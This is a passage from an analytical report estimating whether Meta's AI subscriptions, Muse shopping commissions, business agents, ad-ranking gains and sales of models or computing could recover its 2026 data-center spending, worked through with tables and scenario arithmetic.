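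If Meta kept half of each $100 monthly fee, 42 million Muse Maximum subscribers, or about 4% of a billion users, would alone cover the $25.5 billion. Each would have to pay $1,200 a year, although Meta expects the free version to satisfy most users. To keep half the fee after a 15% commission, Meta would have to spend less than about $35 a month on computing for the average subscriber, even though these would be its heaviest users. Even after a tenfold efficiency improvement, $35 would pay for only about an eighth of the Maximum allowance.

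Businesses are more likely than consumers to pay such prices, since a plan that brings in customers can pay for itself. Meta had already begun charging businesses for its AI agent on June 3, according to the Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg unveils AI agent pricing for Meta stock investors*. Zuckerberg also plans Muse subscriptions for business owners and for companies that want their employees to use Muse at work.

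If 10% of the 200 million business accounts that Evercore cites paid $49.99 a month for Advanced, Meta would collect $12 billion a year and keep perhaps $4.6 billion. It would collect and keep about the same amounts if 1% paid $499 a month for Max. Shops in poorer countries are unlikely to pay either price. Advanced also includes greater visibility, which becomes less valuable as more competitors buy it. To keep millions of businesses paying, Meta would probably need an AI agent that reliably answered customers and closed sales.

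Meta can sell subscriptions along with its glasses. Social Media Today reported that owners who don't subscribe can use the voice-amplifying feature for three hours a month, while Premium removes the limit. It suggested that buyers could see a monthly fee for a device they already owned as an overreach. Truist expected Meta to add cloud storage and longer recording to the paid features. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta aims to build a big software business on top of its hardware rather than price the hardware to make large profits, according to 东方财富网's translation.

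Every 10 million glasses owners who subscribed to Premium would bring in $2.4 billion a year and leave about $0.8 billion after costs. But Reality Labs, which makes the glasses, expects to lose about $15 billion in 2027. Covering that loss would take nearly 190 million Premium subscribers. Meta would have to sell glasses in numbers similar to phones before subscriptions from glasses owners could help pay for data centers.

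It is possible to reach $25.5 billion by combining these, if everything goes well:

| Source | Fees before costs | Contribution after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta One, high case for 2030 | $17.5 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Muse, high case for 2030 | $14.4 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 20 million businesses on Advanced | $12.0 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 20 million glasses owners on Premium | $4.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
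| Total | $48.7 billion | $26.0 billion |

The total assumes that no customer appears in two rows and leaves out the cost of Muse's free users. According to Khan, YouTube and Google One subscriptions brought Google more than $35 billion in 2025, after many years on sale. To reach the total, Meta would have to build a subscription business about 40% larger than that by 2030. That revenue would cover the yearly cost of the equipment bought in 2026 but only 14% of the full bill.

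## Other income expected from the same infrastructure

Every percentage point that AI adds to Meta's advertising revenue is worth about $2.5 billion a year, so less than two points would match the $4.4 billion in fees that Meta One would take in under the middle case for 2030. Advertising is therefore Meta's best hope of recovering its AI spending. Subscriptions are one of several smaller sources, along with business messaging, commissions on purchases made through Muse, and sales of models and computing power. Subscriptions may matter more to Muse than their size suggests, because they could help pay for an agent that most people use for free.

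### How AI raises advertising revenue

Meta's apps choose which posts and ads to show in two steps. A retrieval system picks candidates from an enormous number of posts or ads, and a ranking system orders them by predicting how the person will respond. Better predictions increase viewing time, which makes room for more ads, and lead to more clicks and sales from each ad.

Suppose a shop will pay $20 for each sale, and one in every 1,000 people who see its ad buys something. Each showing of the ad is worth 2 cents to the shop. If better matching raised sales by 15.7%, each showing would be worth about 2.3 cents, and the shop could bid more for it.

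On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li credited improved models with a 15.7% increase in Facebook conversions, which are purchases or other actions an advertiser wants. Clicks rose by 8.3%, so each click became about 7% more likely to lead to a conversion.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do part of this work. On Facebook, they label posts by meaning, which lets the retrieval system suggest a new post before many people have reacted to it. In the ad system, a model processes an ad's content and a person's preferences together, whereas the older method scored every possible ad separately.

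The table lists the main gains Li reported in July and October 2026. The October figures come from 东方财富网's translation of the call.

| Reported in | What Meta changed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| July | Ranking of Instagram Reels (short videos), using more of a person's history | 0.15% more sessions on Instagram |
| July | Models of users' interests, combined with a new ad-ranking model | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
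| July | Early tests of language models that interpret users' preferences | 1% more conversions in advertisers' apps from Instagram |
| October | Relevance of Instagram Reels | Over 4% more time spent watching Reels |
| October | New retrieval system for Facebook | 1% more time spent watching Reels |

These percentages can't be added together, because they measure different things in different apps. They also aren't percentages of revenue. An advertiser with a fixed budget may get more sales without paying Meta more, at least until it decides to raise that budget. Some of the extra time people spend on Reels probably replaces time they would have spent elsewhere in the same app.

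Even so, tiny gains are valuable at Meta's size. Li called the 0.15% improvement in July the largest from any single update to Reels ranking. If it raised revenue from half of Meta's advertising by the same percentage, it would bring in about $190 million a year, more than a third of what Meta One earns now.

### What one percentage point is worth

Meta's advertising revenue was $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so one percentage point is worth

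$63.1 billion × 1% × 4 ≈ $2.5 billion a year.

Meta's profit from that revenue is less certain. In the second quarter, Meta's apps made an operating profit of 39 cents on each dollar of revenue, according to Meta's release. At that margin, a percentage point would add about $1 billion of profit. But Meta probably keeps more than 39 cents of each additional dollar, because the average margin includes salaries and research costs that wouldn't grow with a slightly better ad system.

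To cover the $25.5 billion yearly cost of the equipment bought in 2026, Meta would need about ten percentage points of extra revenue growth if all the added revenue were profit, or 26 points at its average margin. Advertising revenue grew by 26% in the year to the third quarter, but it is hard to know how much of that growth came from AI.

### Why not all of the growth comes from AI

Li gave several other causes. The table separates growth in the number of ads from growth in their average price, and shows how fast revenue would have grown if exchange rates had stayed the same.

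| Quarter of 2026 | Ads shown | Price per ad | Advertising revenue | Revenue without currency changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +19% | +12% | +33% | +29% |
| Second | +14% | +12% | +27% | +26% |
| Third | +10% | +14% | +26% | +26% |

Exchange rates added about $1.7 billion to advertising revenue in the first quarter and $0.7 billion in the second. They account for more than half of the slowdown in growth from 33% to 26%, so the slowdown is weak evidence that AI had stopped helping.

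The number of people using Meta's apps each day also grew, by 3% in the year to the third quarter, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). If new users saw as many ads as everyone else and advertisers paid as much to reach them, the growth not explained by new users would be about 22%.

Some of that 22% came from showing more ads to the same people. Li mentioned changes to how many ads appear among posts, and Meta has also been adding ads in new places. It finished introducing ads worldwide on Threads in the second quarter and was still expanding them in WhatsApp's Status feature. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* had already named new places for ads and additional users as the two ways Meta increases the number of ads it can sell, and described AI as the key to higher prices.

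But prices don't isolate the effect of AI either. Li attributed part of the increase in both the second and third quarters to better economic conditions than a year earlier. On the other hand, the number of ads grew quickly in places and formats where ads are cheap, which lowers the average price. AI may therefore have raised the value of a typical ad by more than the average price indicates.

Meta doesn't publish an estimate of what it would have earned from advertising without AI. Its third-quarter advertising revenue rose by about $13 billion from a year earlier, or $52 billion at an annual rate. The next table shows how much revenue AI would have added if it had caused different shares of that growth.

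| Share of the growth due to AI | Extra revenue a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5.2 billion |
| 25% | $13 billion |
| 50% | $26 billion |

The amount in the 10% row is more than Meta One would collect in fees in the middle case for 2030. At 50%, one year's growth would be as large as the yearly cost of the equipment bought in 2026, before subtracting other expenses. But some of those gains came from older servers, and some of the new servers train models that have little to do with advertising.

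The effect on profit has been much smaller so far. In the third quarter, revenue rose $13.4 billion from a year earlier and costs rose $20.9 billion, according to Meta's release. Excluding the $9.9 billion legal settlement, costs rose $11.0 billion, leaving only $2.3 billion of the additional revenue as operating profit. Not all of the added cost was for AI, but Li named infrastructure and AI tokens bought from other companies among the main reasons for the increase.

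Subscribers use computing power that could improve ads, so Meta has to weigh their fees against what that computing power would earn from advertising. In July, Li said Meta did not have enough capacity even for all the profitable uses in its existing business, and in October Zuckerberg said the company had not yet found a limit to how much computing could improve that business.

### WhatsApp messages and business agents

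WhatsApp paid messaging is the largest non-advertising source of income that Meta is likely to expand with AI. It brings in somewhere between $2.0 billion and $3.2 billion a year. But most of today's messaging revenue isn't a return on AI spending, because sending messages such as delivery updates doesn't require new data centers.

Business agents, which deal with customers in WhatsApp, Messenger and now Instagram, could change that. Meta reported that more than a million businesses were using one each week by July 2026. Zuckerberg wants to develop them into a service that helps someone start and run a whole business.

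In July, Li gave the example of Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations. Its agent handles a booking from choosing the car to paying for it, and a returning customer can book in as few as three messages. Movida reported that, over one month, the agent resolved 85% of WhatsApp conversations without human help and daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year earlier.

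The 85% figure is more useful because it gives some indication of how much staff time the agent saves. The 44% may include customers who used to book by phone or on Movida's website, and ordinary business growth. Meta also had good reason to choose a customer with unusually good results.

Zuckerberg said some businesses will subscribe to business agents and others will pay by usage, but he expected Meta to charge for more of these products only when they achieve a result. Much of Meta's advertising already works this way. He thought charging for results would eventually let Meta auction its computing power, so that scarce capacity went to the tasks businesses valued most.

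A million businesses would each have to pay about $208 a month to bring in $2.5 billion a year, while ten million would each have to pay about $21 a month. The lower price seems more realistic for small shops, and Meta could recruit from the hundreds of millions of small businesses on its apps. Part of the money would be Meta One revenue, because the professional plans include replies from the business agent. Adding separate forecasts for business agents and Meta One would therefore count those fees twice.

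### How Zuckerberg expects Muse to make money

On the October call, Zuckerberg set out a plan in which most people use Muse for free and the money comes from several other places:

- Shops pay Meta a commission when Muse helps complete a sale.
- People who want more computing or the most advanced models pay for a subscription.
- Business owners who want Muse to help them grow, and companies that want it for work, also subscribe.
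- Users can connect Muse to Meta's other apps, which can then choose posts and ads that suit them better.

Only two of the four are subscriptions, and Zuckerberg emphasized shopping most, which is the most common use of Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, that about a quarter of them used it on any given day, and that their average order was above $200. Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits during the first week.

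东方财富网's translation adds that more than a quarter of Muse's users had done something related to shopping. That could include comparing prices without buying, so we can't tell how many of them bought anything. The $200 average includes travel, so a few expensive flights could have raised it considerably.

Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reported that Zuckerberg expected Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps, which already bring in several hundred dollars a year for each American user. He expected Muse to reach "an even higher level over time" because people were already buying so much through it.

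### What commissions might bring in

Meta has not given a commission rate. Suppose it charges 3%, a quarter of Muse's 10 million users shop, and each shopper places one $200 order a month. The yearly income would be

10 million × 25% × 12 × $200 × 3% = $180 million.

That is about a third of what Meta One earns now and would cover only 16% of the $1.1 billion a year that Muse costs to run at Morgan Stanley's central estimate.

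Both the number of users and the rate could rise a great deal. The next table keeps the assumption that a quarter of users place one $200 order a month.

| Muse users | Purchases a year | At 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $6 billion | $0.12 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 100 million | $60 billion | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| 1 billion | $600 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |

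The bottom row is very optimistic because it assumes that people worldwide would spend as much through Muse as its early users in two rich countries. For comparison, US online retail sales totaled about $1.2 trillion in 2024.

The same assumptions can be used to test Zuckerberg's claim about revenue per user. At a 3% commission, the 2.5 million shoppers bring in $72 each a year, or $18 when spread over everyone with a Muse account. To reach $300 per account from commissions alone, the average user would have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse. If a quarter of users shopped, each shopper would have to spend $40,000.

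The claim is easier to believe at a higher rate. At 10%, the average user would need to spend $3,000 a year, or $12,000 per shopper if only a quarter of users shopped. Travel could raise the average rate, because hotels commonly pay booking sites 15% or more. Subscriptions would add only about $14 per account if 5% of users paid an average of $288 a year.

For American users, the claim could be true if Muse handles a large part of a household's spending or if shops accept high commissions. Nothing Meta reported in October shows that either has happened, and Zuckerberg said that reaching that level would take time.

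### What analysts and shops doubted

Meta usually builds a large audience for a new app before trying to make money from it. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore, asked whether Meta could afford to do that with Muse, given how much more the agent costs to run. Zuckerberg replied that Meta would start earning from Muse "somewhat sooner" than usual, citing the cost of computing and the amount of shopping already taking place, according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*.

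Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked about a future in which people's agents buy directly from businesses' agents. Zuckerberg wants Muse to communicate with a shop's agent rather than navigate a website. That could make purchases quicker and use less computing, but shops would have to build agents and agree to deal with Muse.

*Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported that Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, had opened its checkout to Muse, Meta's AI agent, but that Amazon had blocked Muse from its website. Meta therefore can't earn commissions on Muse purchases from Amazon, the largest online store in the United States.

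Other retailers allow AI agents but set the rules for them, as PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) described in October. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. A retailer with that much control may also be able to negotiate a low commission.

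*Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers Meta's efforts to answer online sellers' concerns about how Muse uses their websites. Meta is also working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a common standard for secure dealings between customers' agents and businesses' agents. Li still expected adoption to be "uneven", because businesses fear losing their direct relationship with customers.

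Those fears are reasonable. If people let Muse choose where to buy instead of visiting shops' websites, Meta would have much more influence over where they spent their money. Shops might then have to accept higher commissions, which would help Meta recover its costs. But if users suspected that Muse favoured the shops that paid the most, they would have less reason to trust it with their shopping. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) noted in September that Muse had topped the App Store rankings within ten days, but described trust and willingness to pay as the harder questions.

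Shops also need to know whether an order is new business. Sunny K S pointed out that a merchant gains little by paying for a purchase the customer would have made anyway. Meta likewise gains little if commissions only replace ad spending. Suppose a shop now spends $10 on Instagram ads for each $200 sale. If Muse brought in the same sale for a 5% commission, also $10, and the shop cut its advertising by that amount, Meta would earn nothing extra and would have to pay for Muse's computing.

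Some analysts were doubtful, but in the Morningstar note *Meta Earnings*, Khan (2026) regarded the growth in advertising and the adoption of Muse as early signs that Meta's AI plan was working. The evidence from advertising is much stronger because advertisers are already paying, while Muse's figures so far mostly measure use.

### Selling models and computing power

Meta began selling access to its Muse Spark model in the summer of 2026 through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. By October it had set up a business for large customers, led by CJ Desai, that will also sell access to Muse Wonder and a programming tool called Muse Code.

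Zuckerberg's argument for this business is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. Once Meta has paid to train Muse Wonder, each additional customer adds only the cost of answering their requests. Selling the model to companies therefore brings in more revenue to cover the same training cost.

Renting out the computers themselves would be simpler. In July, Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its computing capacity at "a significant premium" over what it had paid, but he didn't say how large the premium was or announce a sale. If Meta rented out a single one-gigawatt data center for 20% more than the $7.63 billion a year that Morgan Stanley estimates it costs, it would keep about $1.5 billion a year, two-thirds of what Meta One would contribute in the middle case for 2030.

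Selling answers from a model could be far more profitable, as Zuckerberg also argued. The same site could process about 34,000 trillion tokens a year. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, selling them all would bring in $34 billion and leave $26 billion after infrastructure costs. But Meta would need customers for about six times as many tokens as Google would process in a year across all its products at its May 2025 rate. If Meta sold only a tenth of the site's tokens, the site would bring in $3.4 billion and lose money.

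Zuckerberg thought it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's computing capacity for a short-term profit when the company could build products on it. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked why Meta was considering selling computing power while buying it from other companies. Zuckerberg answered that there wasn't nearly enough computing power to meet demand inside or outside Meta.

This shortage makes renting out servers a useful fallback, because Meta could recover some of its costs even if its own AI products failed. But Meta would most want to do this if demand for AI had disappointed, when other companies would probably be trying to do the same. That would push down prices and reduce Meta's rental income when it needed the money.

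Selling to large companies is also fairly new to Meta. Zuckerberg called it "somewhat of a new muscle", and rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have many business customers. In July, Nowak asked which of the new businesses would be first to show investors a measurable return in 2026 or 2027. Zuckerberg was optimistic about all of them and didn't choose one. In its summary of the October call, 东方财富网 concluded that AI products might begin adding revenue in 2027 but that large-scale revenue would take longer.

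### Where subscriptions rank

The next table shows what each source would need in order to bring in $2.5 billion a year before costs, the amount that one percentage point adds to advertising revenue. The prices and the commission rate are assumptions.

| Source | Needed for $2.5 billion a year | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1% more revenue | Revenue up 26% in a year |
| WhatsApp paid messaging | About twice today's revenue | $2.0 billion to $3.2 billion a year |
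| Business agents | 10 million businesses paying $21 a month | Over 1 million businesses using one each week |
| Muse commissions | $84 billion of purchases at 3% | About $6 billion of purchases in the example |
| Access to models | 2,500 trillion tokens at $1 per million | Not published |
| Meta One | 42 million subscribers paying $60 a year | 15 million subscriptions and trials |

Meta One currently brings in far less revenue than advertising and probably less than WhatsApp messaging. It brings in more than Muse commissions, which Meta has only said it plans to charge. Its prospects are easier to estimate than those of the newer businesses because companies such as Snap have sold similar plans for years. Muse commissions and model sales could eventually bring in much more than Meta One, or very little.

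### A side business or a way to pay for free AI

Subscriptions may be a minor addition to Meta's huge advertising business, judging by their size and how Meta's executives talk about them. In July, Li introduced subscriptions and model sales as "two additional revenue streams" after a long account of improvements to recommendations and ads. Zuckerberg discussed Meta One in two sentences of his opening remarks.

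The contents of Meta One's plans also fit this view. Most subscribers have probably bought an app plan, which includes no AI allowance. A payment for WhatsApp stickers adds a few dollars to Meta's profit but doesn't help Meta decide who gets to use its scarce computing power.

The other view is that subscriptions let Meta offer an expensive agent to billions of people. A small number of heavy users pay for extra computing, while everyone else uses a limited version for free. The design of Muse supports this view, since its $20 and $100 plans add almost nothing except capacity. Zuckerberg's decision to start charging earlier than usual because of the computing bill also supports it.

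Suppose a billion people set up Muse, a quarter of them use it each day, and the cost of each daily user falls tenfold to $3.70 a month. Muse would then cost about $925 million a month to run. If each subscriber left Meta $12 a month after costs, as in the high case for Muse, 77 million subscribers could pay for everyone else. That is 7.7% of users, a little below the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who pay.

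Subscriptions could therefore support a free agent, but only if Meta achieves the tenfold improvement and Muse attracts paying customers about as well as ChatGPT does. Without the improvement, more than three-quarters of users would have to pay. Commissions might cover more of the cost. A 3% commission would cover the same bill if users bought about $370 billion of goods and services through Muse each year, or $31 per user per month.

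The limits on free use help even when heavy users don't subscribe, because they free up computing power that could improve Meta's ads.

The evidence so far supports the first view for Meta One, whose income is small and comes mostly from features that need little AI. The second view describes Meta's plan for Muse well, but Meta hasn't published how many of the agent's 10 million users pay.
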